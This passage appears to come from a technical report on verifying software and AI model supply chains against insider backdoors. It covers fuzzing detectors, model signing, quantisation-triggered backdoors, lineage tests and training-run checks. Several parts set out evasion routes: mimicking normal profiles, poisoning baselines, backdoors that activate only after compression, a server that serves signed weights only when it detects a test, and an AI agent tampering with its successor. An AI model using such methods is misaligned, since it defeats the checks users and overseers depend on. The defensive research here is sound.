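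The most promising way to evade Lily is mimicry. Lily cannot detect a backdoor that always produces a normal profile, and Kokkonis and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such a backdoor, although they think it is difficult in practice. The difficulty depends on the backdoor. If a hidden password leads to an ordinary successful login, and one of the saved inputs also logs in successfully, the two profiles are the same and Lily will treat the hidden password as safe. Lily did catch a hard-coded password in sudo, a program for running commands with another user's rights, so none of the saved inputs there can have produced the same profile. Lily would probably have missed the edits to the "trust this browser" feature in PRWeaver, because accepting an expired cookie takes the same system calls as accepting a valid one.

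Lily would probably have missed the xz backdoor as well. Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on it or include it among the three attacks they believe Lily would have stopped. A fuzzer could not have produced the signed command that triggered the backdoor, and fuzzing the compression library by itself would not have run the code inside sshd. The extra processor time that led to the backdoor's discovery does not appear in a system-call profile.

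Kokkonis and colleagues point out that code a fuzzer cannot reach may attract attention, because many projects publish reports of which lines their tests cover. They suggest this may be why the xz attackers interfered with fuzzing. But the build script inserted the xz payload as precompiled code, so the payload had no source lines that a coverage report could list.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

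Because almost every commit is safe, even a 0.2% false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, then for every 10,000 commits Lily would raise about 0.002 × 9,999 ≈ 20 false alarms and detect 0.9 backdoors on average, so about one alarm in 23 would be real.

More generally, if p is the share of commits with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

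pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If a detector flags a fraction d = 0.9 of backdoored commits and f = 0.002 of clean ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that a commit has a backdoor by d/f = 450. That is strong evidence, but if the fraction of commits with backdoors, p, is 1 in 10,000, an alarm only raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:22. Nobody knows the true value of p. If it were 1 in 100,000, every 100,000 commits would produce an average of about 200 false alarms and 0.9 detections.

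A detector by Ganz and colleagues, which looks for unusual contributor behaviour in a project's Git history, would raise far more false alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues report that it detected 15 of 19 attacks with an average false alarm rate of 10.75%, which would mean more than 1,000 false alarms per 10,000 commits.

Whether a project can tolerate 20 false alarms depends on how quickly they arrive and how long each takes to check. PHP has had roughly 4,700 commits a year since 2011, so Lily's average false-alarm rate would give it about nine false alarms a year. But Lily did worse on PHP than on most projects, with false alarms in 12 of 720 runs, and at that rate PHP would get nearly 80 a year. Lily's reports on backdoored releases averaged no more than 12 lines, which a maintainer can read in minutes. Kokkonis and colleagues do not give the length of false-alarm reports, and confirming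 that an odd change is harmless may take longer than recognising a shell.

Running Lily more times on each commit detects more backdoors but also raises more false alarms. If a project had run it 20 times on each commit in the trial and investigated any alarm, it would have caught all 13 backdoored commits, but it would also have investigated seven of the 432 safe ones. That is 1.6%, or about 160 false alarms per 10,000 safe commits.

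### The tj-actions attack

A baseline for one narrow task can be much simpler than Lily's. On 14 March 2025, comparison with one such baseline exposed an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component that GitHub workflows use to identify the files a commit has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it.

The attackers had obtained an access token for the automation account that maintained the component. They made a malicious commit and moved the version tags to it, as other attackers did with Trivy a year later. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 affected tags. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers disguised the commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that routinely updates dependencies.

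The altered component downloaded a Python script that searched the build machine's memory for passwords and keys. It then printed them, lightly encoded, in the build log. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attackers could collect the secrets without any program sending them anywhere.

Some projects ran Harden-Runner, a monitoring tool from the security company StepSecurity. The tool records which network addresses each job contacts during its first few runs, then marks any new address as anomalous (StepSecurity, *Harden-Runner*). The malicious script came from gist.githubusercontent.com, which these jobs had not contacted before. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that StepSecurity noticed the new address and had confirmed by 17:00 UTC that most versions were compromised. StepSecurity puts the start of the attack at about 16:00 and Esler at 16:57, so detection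 took at most about an hour. Unit 42 also credits StepSecurity with the discovery.

The monitoring worked because the job was predictable. A workflow step that lists changed files does not need to download a script from a page where any GitHub user can post text. But the address belongs to GitHub, so a project that treated all of GitHub's addresses as normal would not have flagged the download.

Harden-Runner's alarm also depended on the attackers' choice to download the script from a new address. The theft itself used only the build log, so if the attackers had put the whole script in the component, the job would have contacted no new address. After the alarm, workflows that used the altered tags could still leak secrets until GitHub removed the component at 14:00 UTC the next day, 21 hours after StepSecurity had confirmed the compromise. A project that had blocked all unlisted addresses,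 instead of just recording them, would have stopped the download.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

The component in tj-actions misbehaved every time it ran, but a backdoor that waits for a particular date can pass any number of tests on other days. To evade such tests, the SolarWinds attackers made SUNBURST stay inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The longest-running example is probably a lottery fraud by Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for lotteries across the United States.

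Tipton wrote the software for the association's number generators. Forgrave (2018), in *The Man Who Cracked the Lottery*, a New York Times Magazine article republished by Artful Living, describes how a generator was supposed to work. It measured background radiation with a Geiger counter and used the unpredictable reading as a seed, the starting value for a formula that produced the winning numbers. Anyone who knew both the seed and the formula could calculate those numbers.

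The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what investigators found on three of these machines. An altered file replaced the random seed with predictable ones if three conditions held:

- it was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year, which in most years means 27 May, 23 November or 29 December;
- it was a Wednesday or a Saturday;
- the draw took place after 8 p.m.

Four draws of Wisconsin's Megabucks game met these conditions between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010. The game had two draws a week, so the generator misbehaved in about one draw in 80, and even then its output looked like any other set of lottery numbers.

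Before such a draw, Tipton set a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. For the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, this reduced almost 11 million possible combinations to a few hundred. Tipton bought the winning ticket, worth $16.5 million, and friends tried to claim the money.

Accounts differ on how the altered code got past certification. Tipton told prosecutors that Gaming Laboratories International, which tests gambling equipment, had approved the code before the association sent machines containing it to other states. According to the Wisconsin complaint, though, the file on the machines differed from the one the association had submitted for outside checking. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* likewise reported that somebody had installed the extra code after the review. Tipton's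 friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had boasted of compiling the program on camera while an outside auditor watched, then using a substitute file with the same size and checksum.

These accounts imply different failures. If the certified version contained the altered code, the reviewers missed it in the source, although Tipton had not hidden it especially well. If Tipton swapped the file after certification, comparing a modern hash of the installed file with that of the certified one would have exposed the change. An ordinary checksum could have missed it, because checksums are designed to catch accidental damage and two different files can share one.

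Testing the output would have helped in either case only if the testers had chosen the right date. The testing company, now called GLI, says its analysis of a number generator has three parts: a review of the source code, statistical analysis of the output, and verification of the software (GLI, 2016). On nearly every day of the year, Tipton's generator would have passed the statistical part because its numbers were random. If a tester had set the clock to the evening of 29 December in a year when that date fell on a Wednesday and run 1,000 draws, most of the results would have been repeats. A fair generator with 11 million possible results would probably have produced no repeats.

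A tester can therefore look for this kind of trigger by setting the clock to the date of each draw in the coming years. Tipton could have chosen a condition that is harder to search for, such as a date combined with a particular jackpot. No test exposed the fraud. Lottery officials grew suspicious when somebody tried to claim the Hot Lotto prize anonymously, and colleagues recognised Tipton's voice on a video from the shop that sold the ticket. Investigators found the code in January 2016, more than ten years after the first rigged draw, on machines that Wisconsin happened to have kept in storage. They set those machines to the dates of the four draws and reproduced the winning numbers exactly.

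### Programs that are allowed to do almost anything

Baselines work best for programs that do little. The components that an insider would most like to subvert often have such broad privileges that their normal use includes most of what an attacker might want to do. A backup program reads every file and sends copies to another computer. A security scanner opens files that contain passwords. SolarWinds' Orion connects to equipment throughout a company's network to manage it. The server program sshd starts shells with full privileges for administrators every day, so a record that it has started one is little help in identifying who asked for it.

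A verifier can respond by recording more detail. Nearly every job on GitHub Actions has to contact github.com, so the address alone is uninformative. With a commercial licence, Harden-Runner also examines the requests and marks a job as anomalous if it sends data to another organisation's GitHub account. For a backup program, the verifier might record how much data it sends to each destination and at what hours. But each added detail is another way for legitimate use to look abnormal, so the false alarm rate tends to rise.

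It may be better to restrict the program. A scanner that can read files but has no network access cannot send passwords anywhere, and an operator can usually download its updates separately. Narrower permissions also make the baseline more useful, because a refused request clearly shows that the program tried something outside its job. This does not work for every tool. A backup program must read files and copy them elsewhere, although its operator can encrypt the files first and limit the program to one destination.

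### Baselines recorded after the alteration

A baseline records what a program did, so if the program was already subverted, its malicious behaviour counts as normal. Harden-Runner, for example, builds its baseline from a job's first few runs. If a project had started using it on the evening of 14 March 2025, with the altered tj-actions component already in its workflow, the tool would have recorded gist.githubusercontent.com as one of the job's usual addresses.

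Lily has the same weakness. Kokkonis and colleagues state that it detects only backdoors added after the project starts using it. If the old version already contains the backdoor, both versions produce the same profile and Lily treats the input as safe. For example, a distributor who compared xz 5.6.1 with 5.6.0 would have been comparing two backdoored releases.

An attacker can also contaminate Lily's baseline on purpose:

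1. Add code that checks for the trigger but does nothing when it finds it. A check for ":)" in a user name might pass as unfinished work.
2. Wait for the fuzzer to try the trigger. Because the input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it.
3. Add the malicious action in a later version. Lily runs the saved inputs on this version to learn what is normal, and one of them now sets off the backdoor.

When the researchers put 100 such inputs among the saved ones, Lily's detection rate fell from 90% to 54% for commits and from 83% to 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards any saved input that produces different profiles on the two versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to 2.5% of runs for commits and 18% for releases. For 10,000 commits, that means about 250 false alarms instead of 20. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using the strict mode on a random sample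 of changes, so that an attacker cannot know which changes it will cover.

An insider can change what counts as normal in any baseline that its owner keeps updating. For example, the insider might add a useful, honestly described feature that checks for new versions once a day. After a few months, every user's baseline includes the daily connection, and the insider can then send instructions or stolen data through it.

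A verifier who suspects an insider should therefore choose a baseline from before that person had any influence. For xz, this would have meant a version from before February 2022, when Collin merged Tan's first patch. The verifier needs an old copy of the program, or old records that its maintainers could not have edited. Versions so far apart differ by more legitimate changes, which cause more false alarms. Lily's release trials give some idea of how many to expect, since they compared successive Debian versions, which are about two years apart.

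Sometimes no clean version exists, or nobody knows which version is clean. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend auditing a project once with Rosa, their earlier detector, before using Lily. Rosa fuzzes a single version twice, first briefly and then for much longer. It treats the behaviour from the short run as normal, assuming that a few minutes of fuzzing are unlikely to hit a secret trigger, and reports system calls that appear only in the long run. This often takes several hours and typically produces several false alarms per program. The verifier must also set the length of the short run separately for each program, because if the fuzzer hits a trigger during that run, the resulting behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

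## Identifying a model's files and verifying how they were produced

As with any program, a company that downloads an AI model can start by checking whether the files are the ones the developer published and whether the developer made them as described. Signatures work as well for the first check on models as they do on software. The second check is harder because few people can afford to repeat a large training run, and a repeat would usually give different weights anyway.

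### What a model download contains

The weights take up nearly all the space, but the smaller files around them also affect what the model does.

| Part | Purpose | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the network's output | Add a backdoor or substitute another model |
| Loader code | Builds the network and reads in the weights | Run any command on the user's machine |
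| Configuration | Gives the network's dimensions and default settings | Change the settings or make the loader run other code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the network processes, and back | Change the words that the network receives or the user sees |
| Chat template | Combines instructions and conversation into one text for the network | Insert hidden instructions when a certain topic comes up |
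| Quantised copies | Store the weights with fewer digits to save memory | Supply weights that differ from those the developer tested |
| Adapters | Add a small set of weights to a base model | Change the model's decisions on one subject |

A chat template can contain conditions, like a small program. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites researchers who built backdoors entirely in the template. Such a model keeps its original weights, so examining them would not reveal the backdoor.

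The format of a weights file also affects whether it can carry malicious code. Google (2025) warned that models sometimes come with arbitrary code. One reason is that many older files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding data and can run any code when somebody opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offers a tool that automatically converts files to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). Conversion removes malicious code from the file but not a backdoor in the weights, which consists only of numbers.

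### Signing a model and checking the signature

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign all these files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature over a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The procedure is as follows:

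1. The publisher puts the complete release in one folder, including the template, tokenizer and code.
2. The signing tool calculates each file's hash and writes the manifest.
3. The tool signs the manifest with a private key or a short-lived Sigstore certificate, and the publisher releases the signature as a separate file.
4. The user's tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
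5. The tool hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A missing, added or altered file makes the check fail.

Users need to know whose signature to expect. IBM signs its Granite models, though it still calls the feature experimental, and gives the exact account and login service to check. Its command also makes the tool ignore Git's own files. Users should ignore as few files as possible, because the signature does not protect ignored files.

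Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example on that page is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy but not that Meta approved it. Users who follow the page's instructions download NVIDIA's certificate from the catalogue's servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so it would be safer to save the certificate once and reuse it.

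Google and Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, tried signing models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that Kaggle signs in the name of the account that uploads the model. Publishers have to do almost nothing, but anyone who steals an account also gets valid signatures, as happened with npm packages. The signatures go into Sigstore's public log. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool that carries out these steps, advises publishers to monitor that log.

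Many models have no signature. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record a missing signature as an open risk and to "establish provenance before behavior". They reason that tests can show how a file behaves but can never identify it.

Publishers often sign only a model's weights, and people treat its templates and settings as files that anyone may edit after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this practice. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have blocked the attack.

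### Swaps before and after signing

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the term "model swap" for an attack in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with it. The paper recommends signing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and verifying them at each stage. If an attacker swaps the weights after the developer signs them, the hashes no longer match. If the attacker swaps them before signing, or poisons the training data, the developer signs the subverted model and every later check of that signature succeeds.

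Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the altered model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. If Alibaba had signed the original, anyone who checked for its signature would have detected the altered copy. But ProjectDiscovery could have signed the copy in its own name, and an insider at any developer could add such a backdoor before the developer signs the model.

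### Models that misbehave only after compression

Users often run a different version of the weights from the one the developer signed. Developers usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, which makes a large model too big for an ordinary computer. Quantisation reduces this to eight, four or fewer bits. The simplest method divides each weight w by a scale s and stores the nearest whole number, q = round(w/s). The computer later uses s × q in place of w.

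With a scale of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3, and the computer treats both as 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore compress to the same file, and only some of them behave well. An attacker can look for a model that behaves well at full precision but is malicious once compressed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) did this for GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. They made three altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different hidden behaviour, and compressed them to a common four-bit type.

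| Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the model that was altered to write insecure code looked much safer than the original, so a careful user might have preferred it. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about one percentage point or less after compression. The researchers could also prepare one model for nine GGUF types at once, and the share of its code that was safe fell to between 11% and 44%, depending on the type.

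The attack carries over less reliably to other quantisation methods. With GPTQ, which also uses sample data to reduce errors, a smaller model's share of safe code fell from 96% to 43%, but hardly any answers contained the planted word. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, found similar variation in altered models that translated military messages from English to Ukrainian. The researchers measured no confusion of friend and enemy at full precision, but after compression the models swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Dardini and colleagues point out that insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they may know which method the organisation will use.

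An attacker may not need to alter the base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that work correctly with the full-precision base model but misbehave when the user quantises it. One content-moderation adapter labels a chosen category of forbidden requests as safe. The rounding errors in the quantised model and the subject of the request together trigger the backdoor, so the request needs no secret phrase. Li and colleagues trained the adapters on several quantisation methods so that the attack would also work with settings the attacker had not seen.

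In these attacks, as in the one on SolarWinds, a reviewer sees a clean original while users get a malicious result. The SolarWinds attackers interfered with the build, but here the quantiser works correctly and the attacker has prepared the weights it processes. Quantising the same weights again would therefore reproduce the malicious file exactly.

The verifier therefore has to test the compressed model. Li and colleagues propose running both the original and the compressed model on the same inputs, whose correct answers are known, and looking for kinds of input on which the compressed model makes mistakes that the original doesn't. The user should run this test with the exact settings they plan to use and repeat it when those settings change. The test will miss a backdoor if no test input falls in the category the attacker chose.

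Egashira and colleagues also tested disabling such backdoors by adding a little random noise to the weights before compressing them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 returned the code Llama 3.1 8B generated to its original level of safety. Qwen2.5 3B needed 0.001, which noticeably harmed Llama, so users would have to find the right level for each model by experiment.

### Rebuilding a quantised file

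Most people who use a GGUF file download it from a volunteer or company that quantised the developer's weights, and that party could alter the result. Such tampering is a much closer match to SolarWinds. An independent verifier can expose it by repeating the quantisation from the signed weights and comparing hashes.

Liu and Tsai checked whether this would be possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. The full-precision weights and any sample data used in compression were available for up to 148 of these. None of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantiser, so a verifier who found a mismatch could not have told whether it came from tampering or from a difference in how the quantiser was built.

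They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. When they followed the published descriptions, only one matched. They found that the descriptions omitted a compiler setting and the number of bits the publisher had used for each part of the network. When they supplied both, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM one.

The compiler setting controls whether the processor may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The tiny difference sometimes makes the quantiser choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers. Turning the feature off made the tested four- and five-bit files identical on both types of processor. Liu and Tsai checked one model for loss of quality and measured none. As of September 2026, the standard quantisation program still did not turn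 the feature off by default.

Many quantisers first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the publisher's own text, and none of the 186 sets of estimates exactly matched the publisher's. They typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file. Publishers therefore need to release the estimates themselves, and the build record should include a hash of them.

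A verifier that accepts a file merely close to the rebuilt one leaves room for tampering, and Liu and Tsai measured how much. If the verifier does not know which kind of machine made the file, an attacker could hide about two million small, random edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Carefully chosen edits can have a larger effect with fewer changes. By slightly changing only the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected this change, which only an exact comparison would have caught.

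Exact comparison conflicts with Egashira and colleagues' defence, which adds random noise and so produces a different file every time. A publisher who wants both would have to record the random number generator's starting value so that a verifier could add the same noise.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Many models have no usable build record, and the descriptions that come with them may be false. For example, a developer may claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. Statistical tests on the model itself can sometimes determine whether it was copied.

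*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test for whether two models are related, which requires the weights of both. The test calculates how likely the models would be to resemble each other so closely if they had been trained separately. If that probability is tiny, the models are probably related. Further training does not easily remove the resemblance. The test still linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 after Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

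In April 2026 the network company Cisco released a free program for the same purpose, the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the models' configurations and, if that is inconclusive, compares five features of their weights, such as the geometric relations between the numbers that represent different words. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the program classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. This result could be wrong if different developers trained the models separately to the same design, so a verifier should confirm it by comparing the weights.

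A verifier who can only send prompts to a model can count how often its outputs match those of the suspected parent. Any two good models will match on many prompts, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also measures how often unrelated models match the parent. The suspect's match rate is evidence that it came from the parent only if it is clearly higher than theirs. The result depends on which unrelated models are chosen, and they should otherwise be as similar to the suspect as possible.

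*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from a parent model by checking whether it reflects the order in which the parent saw its training data. A descendant may reflect that order, which a separately trained model would do only by chance. The test requires a record of the order. Many developers want to keep this secret, but they could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test also requires either a large amount of text generated by the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

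Lineage tests are most useful after someone finds a backdoor in a base model, when other users need to know which models descend from it. They cannot show that a model hasn't been tampered with. ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen does descend from Alibaba's, and a small malicious change will hardly affect the result of a test that still works after months of further training.

### Why retraining seldom gives the same weights

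The equivalent of a reproducible build would be retraining the model from the same data and code and comparing the weights. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, note that developers usually do not disclose the training data. Even with the data, a second run will probably give different weights.

Part of the reason is that computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still changes the last ones.

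At every training step, graphics processors add up the effects of many examples. They divide the work among thousands of small units, and the order in which they combine the results can depend on which unit finishes first, the number of processors and the software version. A different order can change the total. The change may be tiny, but the next step then starts from slightly different weights, and over many thousands of steps two training runs can produce increasingly different weights. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which differ between runs unless someone fixes them.

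Honest retraining can change a model's behavior more than a backdoor does, so a verifier who accepts any retrained model that behaves almost like the original could miss a backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 twice with the same settings but different random choices. The two models' next-word predictions diverged by an average of 0.0566 on a standard measure that is zero for identical predictions. In a separate experiment, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights of another model, Phi-2, so that a trigger made it output a set word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered Phi-2 diverged from the original by an average of 0.000015, almost 4,000 times less. The comparison is rough because it involves different models, but a verifier who tolerated the difference between the two GPT-2 runs would not notice a change like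 the one to Phi-2.

### Checking a training run

In deterministic training, the developer tries to make a second run on suitable hardware give identical weights by fixing every random choice, the order of the data, the software versions and the order of each calculation. A match would show that the recorded data and program produce these weights, ruling out a swap or a secret extra stage of training. Like a matching software build, it would not show that the data is free of poison.

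The main drawback is that a full check requires repeating the whole training run. Fixing the order of the calculations may also slow training, because some processors have to wait for others. The verifier may need the same type of hardware, as Liu and Tsai's results with Intel-type and ARM processors suggest. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable training runs a promising way to audit developers, and warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

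With checkpoints, a verifier can repeat only part of the training run. The developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the end of each, and publishes the hashes of the checkpoints and of the data for each segment. The verifier then chooses some segments at random, repeats the training for each from the checkpoint before it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer must publish the hashes before learning which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise, the developer could falsify only the segments that won't be checked.

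If m of N segments are false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Liu and Tsai use this standard formula for checking parts of a quantised file, and it applies equally here. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats ten, which costs about 1% of the original training. If 100 segments are false, the chance of catching one is 65%. If only one is false, the chance is 1%, and the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments to raise it to 95%.

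So spot checks work well against a developer who invented much of the record, but poorly against an insider who altered one step. Altering one step may be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models with up to 13 billion weights, and a single segment could contain that many. If the insider instead adds the documents to the official dataset, every segment will still pass the check.

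If training isn't deterministic, the verifier has to allow some difference between the weights from rerunning a training segment and those in the saved checkpoint, and an attacker can try to keep their changes within that limit. A limit on the average difference would miss a large change to a few weights, so the verifier should also limit the difference in any single weight.

A complete training record would also be hard to store. Banerjee and Aarne say it might include the weights before and after every step, along with the data, random choices and training program's internal values for that step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 200 gigabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 20 petabytes, not counting the rest of the record. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces the storage needed but makes each segment between them longer,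 so repeating a segment takes more computation.

Some developers may want to prove what data they used without publishing it. They could publish a hash of the dataset before training and show individual parts to an auditor, who would check that the repeated training segments used them. The auditor can also test whether the model predicts the documents in those parts better than similar ones it has never seen, which would suggest that it learned from them. Showing that the developer used nothing else is much harder, because a few hundred extra documents have almost no effect on any average. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that each training step was computed correctly from the hashed data without revealing that data, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the step itself.

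### Checking which weights a server runs

Even if the signed files are sound, someone has to check that the server loads them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used system for running models in data centres. KServe usually downloads a model from online storage whenever a new copy of the server starts. The security checks on a new server run before this download, so they don't cover the weights. An attacker who gains control of the storage can replace the model, and the server will start normally.

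Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify hashes and signatures as part of the download. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. But the proposed check runs only once. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files later, and if the model server restarts on its own, it loads them again without rechecking them. Giving the server read-only access to the files reduces this risk but does not remove it.

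Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend regularly comparing the running model with reference hashes, ideally through a channel that the hardware protects from the operator. The comparison should cover more than the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises existing checks for examining the model's files but not the software that runs them. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that somebody could replace a server's standing instructions with ones that contain a backdoor's trigger.

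Some processors can produce a signed statement about the software they have loaded. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard, Weight Custody Manifest, that uses these statements to control who can run a model. A server receives the key to decrypt the model's weights only after proving that its hardware and software meet the developer's conditions. OPAQUE designed the standard to protect developers from customers who might copy their weights, but customers could use similar evidence to check what a supplier is running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the standard's public tests use artificial certificates and leave out the graphics processor's own proof, so passing them provides little evidence about a real machine. An attacker who has physically extracted a processor's signing key can produce false statements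 that look genuine.

A customer who reaches the model only over the internet can ask someone with a trusted copy to check a sample of its answers. The checker gives the trusted copy the server's answer and looks at the probability the copy assigns to each word in turn. This works better than generating the answer again, because rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ. Suppose the server always picks the most likely word. If it chose a word that the trusted copy puts at 49.9% when another has 50.1%, rounding could explain the choice. If the trusted copy gives the chosen word 0.1%, something is probably wrong.

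The verifier can set the tolerance by measuring how much honest servers' results vary across the types of hardware the supplier might use. A wide tolerance may let the supplier substitute a compressed copy of the model, and even a narrow tolerance may miss a backdoor. The altered Phi-2 and the original gave the same most likely next word on all eight prompts Tanveer tested.

Liu and Tsai list several other ways to verify a model's answers. The server can publish short fingerprints of the network's internal values that small rounding differences affect little. This lets a verifier compare more than the final words, but still requires a tolerance. Other researchers have made the calculations repeatable, so a verifier with the same weights gets exactly the same numbers and needs no tolerance. A third approach uses cryptographic proofs that the server did the calculation correctly.

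A server could use the signed weights only when it detects a test, so any check based on samples also has to prevent this. The supplier can publish a hash of each request and answer as it happens, and the verifier can choose afterwards which exchanges to examine.

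## Reviewing the training data and training code

Repeating a training run cannot reveal poisoned examples in the official dataset or a harmful change to the official training program. A verifier therefore also has to review the data and code, much as a reviewer reads source code before a build.

Reviewers can read training code like any other software. The parts that matter most are those that choose which files to load, filter the data, set the order of the examples and adjust the weights. The data is harder to review. In a program, a reviewer can trace a login check from the line that reads the password to the line that grants access, but training data has no such path to follow. Each example shifts many weights slightly, and the model's behaviour depends on all the examples together, so a reviewer could read every example and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

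### Who inside a developer can change what

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of which comes from the public web. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller collection of example answers and from ratings of its own answers.

Outsiders can tamper with training data that developers collect from the web. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. But an outsider cannot know whether the developer will collect the text or filter it out.

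Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to alter it. That insider may be able to read the filtering program and write examples that pass it. Even so, Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check post-training data less strictly than web data, though they haven't measured this. Developers expect strangers to poison the web, but they may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

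The table lists the main positions that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

| Position | What they can change | Why others may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who train the model | Example answers, training code and weights | Changing these is their daily work, and it attracts less attention than an executive's actions |
| Staff who maintain the data filters | Which examples the filters remove | A weakened filter may look like an ordinary adjustment |
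| Outside data suppliers | The examples they deliver | Suppliers have no established way to prove that their data is sound |
| Executives | Anything, if they can override security controls | They can present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews |
| AI agents that do development work | The code and data they help to produce | Developers already rely on them, and an agent with goals of its own might tamper with its successor |

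Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned that an executive might train a powerful model to covertly advance someone's interests, which is called a secret loyalty. Two-person approval offers little protection if one approver can overrule the other.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu. In an internal notice that November, it accused him of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its computing resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the interference had affected a research project in its commercialisation team but no official projects or other business.

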